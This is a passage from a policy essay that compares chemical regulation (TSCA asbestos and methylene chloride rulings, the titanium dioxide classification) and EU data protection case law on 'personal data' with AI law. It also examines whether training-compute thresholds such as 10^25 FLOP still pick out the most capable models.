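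Even when a compound is listed, another term in the law can keep a rule from applying to it. One company's process for treating plastic containers creates PFAS, and the EPA tried to stop it by calling it a "significant new use", although the process was forty years old. Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* reports that the court rejected the agency's argument that a use is new if the agency had not known about it.

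### Fifty years of "unreasonable risk"

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 relies mainly on a standard. It requires the EPA to restrict chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk" of injury, but gives no figure for how much risk is unreasonable.

The agency's main test of this power was asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre that causes cancer. It began work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and would cost $450 million to $800 million, which is $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

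The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but TSCA then required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, and the EPA had compared a total ban only with doing nothing more. It had not calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace rules would save. It had also declined to assess the substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer, and had counted lives saved only until 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear. The cost per life saved also varied widely between products, which the average did not show. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives, at $43 million to $76 million each.

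In its later clarification of *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1991), the Fifth Circuit left the EPA's asbestos ban in place only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when the agency issued the rule. Rothschild (2024) recounts that after this defeat the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the original Toxic Substances Control Act. The EU banned asbestos by name in 1999, with effect from 2005.

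The comparison makes the American "unreasonable risk" standard look bad, but another major cause of the EPA's defeat was the requirement to find the least burdensome measure, which Congress removed in 2016. The reformed act also requires the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and to evaluate chemicals under their "conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, use and dispose of them.

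Congress still did not define "unreasonable". In June 2025, a former deputy head of the EPA's chemicals office hoped a court would address how the agency should define it, according to Inside EPA's *Former EPA Chemicals Deputy Hopes Court Addresses TSCA Risk Standard* (2025). Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026* notes that nine and a half years after the reform, no court had ruled on a restriction made under the new process.

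The first ruling, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* on 15 September 2026, concerned methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA's 2020 evaluation found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses. The agency later replaced these findings with a single finding for the chemical as a whole. Its 2024 rule banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, including an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with 25 in the existing workplace standard. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the Fifth Circuit struck the rule down because the EPA should have judged each use separately and had assumed, without enough evidence, that workers wear no protective equipment.

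The question of whether to judge the whole or the parts came up with the bicycle, and it arose here under a law that sets no percentage. It is still open in other cases. In August 2026 a group of states argued in a brief published by the California Attorney General (2026) that the EPA was right to judge another solvent, trichloroethylene, as a whole. But Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) had reported in April that the agency planned to drop the previous administration's whole-chemical approach. The statute's wording did not change during this period.

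A federal ban on asbestos has survived in court for now. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) prohibits the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still imported, including in certain gaskets, vehicle brakes and the filters that some chlorine factories use. Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, while a trade union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because none of the challengers had proved its right to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls it the first TSCA asbestos ban to survive an appeal. However, the court did not address whether the EPA had applied the standard correctly, and the rule does not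 cover asbestos already in buildings.

### When the science under the number is in doubt

Numerical limits can also rest on a contested judgement. In October 2019 the European Commission classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment found in paint and toys, as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. According to AIHA (2025), an American association of workplace health specialists, mixtures with 1% or more of the powder had to carry a warning. Any laboratory could check whether a mixture reached 1%, but it was much harder to decide whether the pigment deserved the classification.

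A French health agency proposed the classification in 2016, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). A decisive piece of evidence was the Heinrich study, in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumours. Enough of almost any fine dust will clog a rat's lungs, so the clogging might have caused the tumours, rather than the pigment. How badly the lungs clog depends on the dust's volume, which for a given mass depends on its density. Tiny particles clump together with air between them, so a gram of clumps takes up more room than a gram of solid pigment. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022. Chambers' *Titanium Dioxide General Court Strikes Down Classification as Human Carcinogen* explains that ECHA's risk committee had not properly considered particle density when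 interpreting the study.

France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had gone beyond the proper limits of reviewing a Commission decision (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). In August 2025 the Court of Justice agreed on that point but upheld the annulment, because the committee had not taken every relevant aspect of the study into account. The German testing laboratory eco-institut (2025) told its customers that the labelling duties had lapsed immediately. Nine years after the French proposal, the courts had not decided whether the dust causes cancer in people.

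### What AI law can borrow

Tonnage bands have held up better than compute thresholds are likely to. A tonne of solvent exposes about as many people today as it did in 2006, so the bands have not needed constant revision. Developers, however, get more capable models from the same training compute as their methods improve.

Tonnage and compute thresholds also serve different purposes. REACH uses tonnage mainly to decide how much a company must find out about a substance. Restrictions then depend on evidence of danger, and for the worst substances a company can need permission to use any amount. A compute threshold would follow the same pattern if regulators used it as a first filter and could also designate smaller models for coverage.

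REACH also has four tonnage bands, while most AI laws have one or two thresholds. A company that goes from 99 to 100 tonnes has to add some tests to the data it has already supplied, whereas an AI developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP takes on all the duties of the top tier at once. The company therefore gains less by staying just below the threshold.

As the bicycle dispute shows, anyone drafting a compute threshold should first specify whether to count a single model, everything a developer builds from that model, or all the models of a corporate group. Lists of dangerous capabilities have a problem similar to that of PFAS rules. If a rule named one narrow skill, such as writing a particular kind of malware, it would miss a model with a closely related skill, much as rules on PFOA missed GenX. A broader description would cover that model along with many harmless ones.

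Chemical law also tends to examine substances one at a time. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (August 2026) reported scientists' complaint that EU safety rules ignore the combined effect of chemicals people encounter together. Ten similar substances, each at 30% of its safe level, could add up to three times a safe dose. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the same problem in AI, with two models that are harmless separately and dangerous together.

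The comparison with chemicals is weaker for measurement, because testers can disagree about whether a model has a dangerous skill, and a customer can add the skill after sale. Laboratories will agree on whether a compound contains a fully fluorinated carbon atom, and the compound will not acquire one later. The titanium dioxide case suggests that if the Commission designated a model based on a disputed test, the provider could ask a court whether the Commission had considered everything relevant to interpreting the result. The court could take years to answer, and the model would be obsolete by then.

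ECHA could find out how much companies adjust their volumes to its thresholds, because it holds the exact tonnages, though it publishes only ranges. If far more companies reported 90 to 100 tonnes than 100 to 110, they would almost certainly be managing their volumes to avoid the next band. ECHA could also check how well tonnage works as a proxy for harm. It could take a random sample of substances from the band between 10 and 100 tonnes, run the tests that REACH requires only above 100, and count how many turned out to be seriously harmful. If only 1% did, tonnage would be a good proxy, but if 20% did, the threshold would mostly be a way to save money on testing. Regulators could run the same check on a random sample of AI models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

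## Data protection, where courts fill in a broad definition

EU chemical law relies on quantities that a company can weigh, whereas EU data protection law relies on a broad, one-sentence definition of "personal data" that legislators left regulators and courts to interpret. Supporters of open-ended legal standards expect the meaning of such a definition to become settled as rulings accumulate. Critics reply that companies have to decide now, and that an answer in eight years is little use for a product that will last three years.

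The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, has applied since May 2018. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Legislators took this definition almost unchanged from a 1995 directive. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a "controller". It must have a legal ground for using the data, tell people about that use and answer their requests for copies. These duties apply only to personal data.

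A name with a home address is clearly personal data, but numbers and codes that identify somebody only in combination with other records are harder to classify. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or "another person" is reasonably likely to use. On one reading, data are personal for everyone as soon as anyone could identify the person. On a narrower reading, it depends on whether the particular holder could do so, so a coded blood sample could be personal data for the hospital that keeps the key and anonymous for the laboratory that doesn't.

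### Internet addresses and exam scripts

The politician Patrick Breyer sued the German government for logging the internet addresses of visitors to federal websites. Many of these addresses were dynamic, so they changed from one connection to the next. The websites recorded only the address and the time, but the visitor's internet provider knew whose address it was. In *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), the Court of Justice held that such an address is personal data for the website operator if the operator has a legal way to get the provider's records and is reasonably likely to use it. German law seemed to let operators get these records through the authorities after a cyberattack, but the Court left the German courts to confirm this. A method doesn't count if it is illegal or would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

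Website operators then knew that data could be personal even if somebody else held the names. They didn't know how remote a legal route to those names could be and still count, or whether data would stay personal when passed to someone less able than the sender to identify people.

*Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) concerned the words "relating to". Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the professional body for all the data it held about him, but it refused to hand over his script. Three years earlier the Court had held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application is not in itself personal data, which might have suggested a narrow approach. In *Nowak* it held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. An exam answer shows what the candidate knows, the examiner uses it to judge the candidate, and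 the mark affects the candidate's career. The answers and the examiner's comments were therefore Nowak's personal data, though the exam questions were not. He could not use the right to correct inaccurate data to improve his answers. The Court did not set a limit on "effect", and a great deal of information affects people somehow.

### One code in several hands

EU vehicle law requires manufacturers to give independent garages and parts dealers technical information about their vehicles. A German association of parts dealers sued the truck maker Scania over access to this information, including vehicle identification numbers. In *Scania* (C-319/22, 2023) the Court held that the number is not personal data in itself but becomes so for a dealer that can reasonably link it to an owner, for example because the registration certificate shows both. It is then also personal data, indirectly, for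 the manufacturer that passes it on. The German court still had to determine whether the dealers could make that link.

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, runs a standard that records a web user's consent choices in a string of characters, which advertising companies share. The Belgian data protection authority fined the association €250,000 in 2022. The association replied that it never held the strings. In *IAB Europe* (C-604/22, 2024) the Court held that a string is personal data if someone can combine it with an identifier such as an internet address. The association could reasonably do so, because its members had to give it the information on request. The Court also held that the association could share responsibility for recording users' choices, but not automatically for what advertisers did with them later. National courts still had to decide how much influence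 over a standard makes its author responsible.

*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025) finally dealt with a situation like the hospital and laboratory example, but with a bank regulator and an accounting firm. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular Español in June 2017. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Board then considered whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation. The Board replaced the commenters' names with codes and kept the only key. Several people complained that the Board had not told them about Deloitte.

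The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court overturned that decision in 2023, holding that the question had to be judged from the position of Deloitte, which according to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* had no realistic or lawful way to identify the authors. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the Court found the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, and that the duty to name recipients depends on the controller's viewpoint when it collects the data. The Board therefore should have mentioned Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify the authors. But the Court also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept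 of personal data* notes that their status depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The Court did not decide whether Deloitte could do so.

For example, a hospital might send 5,000 coded head scans to a start-up that trains diagnostic software. The hospital must tell patients about the start-up, but the start-up may fall outside the GDPR unless it can reconstruct faces from the scans and search for them online. If an insurer with its own medical records later buys the start-up, the same scans could become personal data.

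### How long the answers took

| Case | Item in dispute | Ruling | Years since the 1995 definition | Years since the GDPR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breyer* | Dynamic internet addresses | October 2016 | 21.0 | 0.5 |
| *Nowak* | Exam answers and comments | December 2017 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| *Scania* | Vehicle numbers | November 2023 | 28.0 | 7.5 |
| *IAB Europe* | Records of advertising choices | March 2024 | 28.4 | 7.9 |
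| *EDPS v SRB* | Coded comments held by a recipient | September 2025 | 29.9 | 9.4 |

The Court decided *Breyer* and *Nowak* under the 1995 directive and *EDPS v SRB* under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but both laws define personal data in substantially the same way as the GDPR.

It is fairer to count the wait from each dispute than from 1995, when hardly anyone needed to know whether a website log was personal data. Breyer's case had reached a Berlin court by 2008, Nowak asked for his script in 2010, and the complaints about Deloitte date from 2019. By that count, the answers took eight, seven and six years.

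In the meantime, companies could consult guidance on the definition that the EU's data protection authorities published in 2007. It proposed much the same test of content, purpose and result that the Court adopted in *Nowak* ten years later. An exam board that followed it would have handed over the script. But guidance can also be too strict. *EDPS v SRB* rejected the assumption, made by many regulators, that coded data were personal for everyone as long as anyone held the key. A laboratory that took this cautious view may have complied for years with a law that did not apply to it.

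### "The law of everything"

In *The law of everything*, the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova (2018) warned of a definition of personal data with no practical limit. Sensors turn more of the world into data, and better analysis links more of those data to people. One of her examples is weather data from a project on a nightlife street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, which studied how to predict and calm aggressive behaviour, partly through street lighting. Rainfall readings used for that purpose are meant to help influence people in the street, so the readings arguably relate to those people. Purtova predicted that the GDPR's demanding duties would eventually apply to almost everything, and that neither companies nor regulators could cope. She suggested that the law stop using personal data as the trigger for protection and instead look for remedies for the harms that information causes.

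*Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023) replies that the concept is broad but not limitless. The definition supports this, because information must relate to a person and that person must be identifiable. If the street's system records only that it is raining and that about 400 people are outside, no one is identifiable from its data. Purtova could answer that cameras and phone signals will soon reveal who those people are, which is plausible for that street but not for a rain gauge on a farm.

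*Towards a holistic regulatory approach for the European data economy* (2019) argues that the category of non-personal data is illusory. To avoid having to separate personal from non-personal data, it proposes rules for data in general, with data protection built in. Basu observes that most academic analysis had supported the gloomy prediction, yet many countries outside the EU were adopting the EU's definition.

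The case law since 2018 is mixed. *Scania* and *IAB Europe* each brought a new kind of code within the definition of personal data, but under *EDPS v SRB* data can fall outside it for some holders. It is also hard to tell from enforcement whether Purtova was right, because a regulator would leave most uses of data alone whether it was overwhelmed by a limitless law or sensibly ignoring trivial cases.

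### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the matter by amending Article 4(1), in the same Digital Omnibus package as the AI Act amendments that became law in July 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes three new sentences. Information would not be personal data for everyone merely because someone can identify the person. It would not be personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying them. If that organisation passed the information to someone who did have such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient.

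Lawyers who agreed on the aim disagreed on whether the sentences changed the law. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* argues that they only restate existing case law. According to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* (2026), the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, said the sentences went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the definition. They also opposed letting the Commission decide by implementing act when coded data stop being personal. The IAPP's reading fits the first two sentences well, since they closely follow *EDPS v SRB*. On onward transfers the authorities have the better case, because *Scania* treated vehicle numbers as personal data for the manufacturer too when the dealers could identify the owners.

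The governments quickly dropped the new definition, which a draft of 20 February had already removed, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Austria welcomed the removal, while Sweden still wanted an updated definition. The draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), instead added a recital and an article on pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. It followed *Scania* on transfers, so impersonal data can become personal for both the sender and the recipient if the recipient can identify people.

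EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed any new recital because companies can often identify people in coded data by combining datasets. Mikołaj Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, made the opposite complaint, that the Council was giving more power to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Germany proposed exempting certain companies, non-profits and individuals from the GDPR altogether as low-risk, although observers thought this had little chance.

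The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It keeps the wording of Article 4(1) and adds rules on pseudonymisation, with advice from the EDPB. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Parliament had more than 1,500 amendments to consider and expects to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can the two negotiate, so the 1995 definition still applies, and any change would come more than a year after the Commission proposed one.

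Meanwhile, the EDPB has published draft guidelines on anonymisation, open for comment until 30 October. They accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, according to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026). When the Commission asked how Google could anonymise search data before sharing them with rival search engines, the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus (2026), replied that the proposed measures might not be enough to make data anonymous in other cases.

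### A high-risk tier with nine criteria

The GDPR also has a risk tier. Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. Skipping a required assessment can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

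Article 35 names three cases that always require an assessment: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For other processing, the authorities' 2017 guidelines list nine criteria. Processing that meets two of them usually needs an assessment, though meeting one can be enough. A controller whose processing meets two may still skip the assessment if it documents its reasons.

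Suppose the café chain has 200 staff. The plain version of its shift planner uses only their names and availability, while the version that favours the fastest baristas also times their orders at the till.

| Criterion | Plain planner | Planner that ranks baristas |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | No | Yes |
| Automated decisions with significant effects | No | Only if nobody reviews a rota that affects pay |
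| Systematic monitoring | No | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | No | No |
| Large scale | Probably not | Probably not |
| Matching or combining datasets | No | Arguable |
| Vulnerable people, including employees | Yes | Yes |
| Innovative technology | No | Arguable |
| Blocks access to a right, service or contract | No | No |

The plain planner meets one criterion and usually needs no assessment. The ranking version meets three even if the chain wins every arguable point. Each criterion is almost as vague as "high risk", since people can disagree about what is innovative or large, but the total is often clear. The total can also be misleading, because every criterion counts the same. A new app that takes lunch orders from schoolchildren arguably meets two, for vulnerable people and innovative technology, although the worst likely outcome is a wrong order.

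The café chain does this exercise, so the software company does not have to guess how its customers will behave, which is one of the doubts that trouble providers under the AI Act. Mistakes are also less serious under the GDPR. If its threshold is too broad, a company writes an unnecessary report, whereas a provider wrongly placed in the AI Act's high-risk tier has to meet all of that tier's requirements.

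National authorities must also publish lists of processing that always needs an assessment, and the lists differ. France names 14 types of operation and gives recruitment with a selection algorithm as an example, so an employer there can look up a CV ranker. Spain lists 11 criteria and generally requires an assessment if two apply, which leaves the employer to work out how many its system meets. France also has an optional list of operations that need no assessment. For employers with fewer than 250 people, it covers ordinary staff management, which would include the plain planner, but it excludes profiling. The EDPB reviewed 22 draft lists in 2018 and asked for changes to make them more consistent. The Commission's 2025 proposal would replace the national lists with common European ones.

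### A score that was already a decision

A classification can also depend on which company in a chain is treated as making the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In Germany, a bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that it only supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

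If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without protection. The bank might have an employee sign each refusal, so that the decision was no longer solely automated, and it couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding about a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court added that the person must get an intelligible explanation of how the procedure used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

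The ruling puts the duty on the company that can explain the score. But "strongly" is another open term, and whether it applies depends on how each lender uses the score. One lender might refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, a second might refuse 60, and a third might only charge them a slightly higher rate. The agency performs the same calculation for all three, but it is probably making a decision about the first lender's applicants and probably not about the third's. It can find out only by asking the lenders how they use the score. New York City's test of how much weight a hiring tool gets creates the same difficulty for employers.

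Article 22 also avoids the AI Act's uncertainty over whether the bank's five-number credit formula counts as AI, because the formula is plainly automated processing.

A seller of CV-ranking software is only partly in SCHUFA's position. SCHUFA runs its scoring for its own purposes and is a controller, while a software company often ranks CVs on an employer's instructions, which makes the employer the controller. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model resembles SCHUFA even less, because it has never scored the applicant.

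### When a model itself contains personal data

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text, including people's contact details, which raises the question of whether a model's parameters are personal data even when nobody is using the model. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because its parameters record patterns between fragments of words. In September the Irish authority asked for a common position from the EDPB, which adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December.

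The EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model and that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. National authorities judge this case by case and can consider how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known extraction attacks.

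The opinion gives no figure for "insignificant". Suppose a developer makes 10,000 attempts to extract somebody's details and all fail. By the rule of thumb for events that have not occurred, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the public made ten million similar attempts a day, up to 3,000 could succeed. Almost all real requests are about something else, so the actual number of successes would be far lower, but the developer has to estimate it and convince the regulator that the estimate is sound.

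If the model is anonymous, a company that downloads and runs it is not processing personal data merely by storing it. If it isn't, the company needs a legal ground for storing it, and a person might ask the company to erase their data from parameters that nobody can easily edit. Under the approach in *EDPS v SRB*, the same model might be personal data for someone who has the whole model but not for a customer with access only to a chat window, because the first can try extraction methods that the second can't.

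Training raises the same problem, and Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* asks how far developers can go in using coded datasets after the ruling. Under Recital 26, controllers should take account of technological developments. A capable model with web search might recognise who wrote a "coded" complaint from three details in it, so improvements in AI can turn anonymous data back into personal data.

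### What AI law can take from this

The definition's best feature is its flexibility. Legislators wrote it in 1995, and it has since stretched to cover internet addresses, advertising codes and model parameters without an amendment, while the drafters of the AI Act had to add a chapter on general-purpose models before their law was finished. The Council's position would add a clause stating explicitly that companies may train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, though people would have a right to object. Ströbele Romero reports that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed the clause because the GDPR has so far avoided rules for specific technologies, which would need updating with each new technology.

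The main drawback was the wait of six to eight years from dispute to ruling. That is tolerable for exam scripts, which work much as they did in 2010, but an AI model would be obsolete by then. A late ruling would still help with newer models if it set out a general test, as *Nowak* did, but it would help less if it depended on one company's circumstances, as *EDPS v SRB* partly did.

Regulators were much quicker. The EDPB answered the Irish questions in about three months, though the release of ChatGPT had made them pressing two years earlier. Its opinions do not bind the courts, but the nine criteria and the 2007 guidance gave companies something to work with for years. John Braithwaite recommended a similar combination, a binding principle illustrated by non-binding rules. AI authorities could copy this arrangement if they publish the guidance before the duties start.

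They could also put the duty to investigate first, as Article 35 and REACH do, which would make a vague boundary less damaging.

An experiment could test whether the rulings have made the law clearer or only decided the individual cases. Researchers could give several hundred data protection officers the same 50 descriptions of data sharing, such as the hospital's head scans, and ask whether the recipient holds personal data. Half of the officers would work from the law as it stood before *EDPS v SRB*, and the other half would also have the judgment and the new guidelines. If agreement were 60% in the first group and 90% in the second, the definition would be gaining a settled meaning, and AI legislators could rely on an open standard with more confidence. If agreement were near 60% in both groups, thirty years of case law would have done little to help companies classify cases that no court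 has decided.

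## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Judges have interpreted "personal data" to cover internet addresses and advertising codes, but nobody can reinterpret a compute threshold of 10^25 operations that way. A compute threshold works only as long as the models above it are more capable than the models below it. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how closely training compute tracks capability and how long it will keep doing so.

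That year the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as a first filter. As the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord summarizes their argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a threshold lets regulators single out the few models that could be dangerous and leave the great majority alone. The right level depends on how cautious the regulator wants to be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler, places 10^26 FLOP above the frontier of the time, 10^25 at the frontier and 10^24 below it. The lowest threshold is the safest, but it may burden developers whose models are harmless.

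Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari recounts her argument, training compute has no stable relationship with risk, and developers can get more out of a model after training by changing how they run it. Both sides accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy but disagreed about how large the error is. Models released since then give some evidence.

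### How many models are above each line

Many models soon exceed a compute threshold set at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found only two models from 2020 above 10^23 FLOP, but more than 40 from 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the total at 324 or more by May 2025. The forecasts in the table come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

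| Line | Models counted | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2 from 2020; at least 324 in total by May 2025 | None given |
| 10^25 FLOP | 24 by the end of 2024; 33 by mid-2025 | About 77 by the end of 2026; 165 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | The first, xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025 | 24 by the end of 2026; 81 by the end of 2028 |

Epoch AI similarly forecasts about 30 models above the highest compute threshold by the start of 2027. It expects more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios range from 61 to 528.

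Outsiders cannot count these models exactly. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates above 10^25 as high-precision, and it lists another 22 models that are probably below that threshold but might not be. For many closed models, it estimates training compute from benchmark scores. Regulators can do better because they can ask the company.

The forecast implies that about 32 models will cross the European line during 2026. Belfield's case for thresholds assumed 5 to 20 notices a year, so the EU's workload may already be larger, and many of the notices will concern models well short of the most advanced. Epoch AI's list includes Aramco Metabrain AI, at 1.1 × 10^25, and the original GPT-4 from 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, 46 times the European line.

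### What a fixed line means after three years

Developers also keep learning to get the same result from less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives that example and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

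Other estimates are both higher and lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of roughly 3 or 4 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI development, gets 60 times a year from a weighted average and 16 times from the median of the same data.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today, using the Commission's assumptions about the H100 chip.

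| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over three years | Compute for the same capability | Time on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1,000 chips for 9 days |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^22 | 8 chips for 29 days |
| 60 times | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^19 | 1 chip for 26 hours |

At the middle rate, a company with a single server could match today's top-tier models in three years. Training its model would take less than 10^23 FLOP, so the model would not even count as general-purpose under the Commission's indicative test.

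The last row is hard to believe and shows the danger of extending a fast rate for three years. Researchers usually estimate these rates by picking a benchmark score and tracking how little compute successive models needed to reach it, which often leaves a handful of data points. Developers can also train for the benchmark. And some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older network design to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If other gains work the same way, a small run in 2029 will benefit less than the headline rates suggest. But even if efficiency only triples each year, after three years a model trained with 1/27 of 10^25 FLOP could do what a model at that threshold does now, and the threshold would miss it.

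The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while falling compute needs are a reason to lower it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the threshold must come down if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Which correction is right depends on what the law is for. The AI Act's relative definition of its top tier favours a higher threshold, while a law against a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen, needs a lower one, so no single threshold can serve both purposes for long.

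### Strong models below the line

The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own comparisons, it roughly matched GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the standard formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported 2.8 million chip-hours give about 5 × 10^24 under the Commission's hardware assumptions. Both figures are below the European threshold, and the lower one is less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4o.

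A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further to reason step by step. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The extra training would have needed about twice as much compute as V3's original run to bring the total to 10^25.

Epoch AI has a method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That supports Heim and Koessler, because the method could not work if compute and capability were unrelated. But the errors matter near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, so it was below the threshold by compute and above it by performance. Epoch AI did not try the method on reasoning models. It judges that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini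 and o4-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP each.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, add to the problem because they are close behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of October 2026, the best of them in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 3.5 in that time. A closed model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could then have an open equivalent trained with 8.6 × 10^24, below the European threshold.

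### Compute spent on running the model

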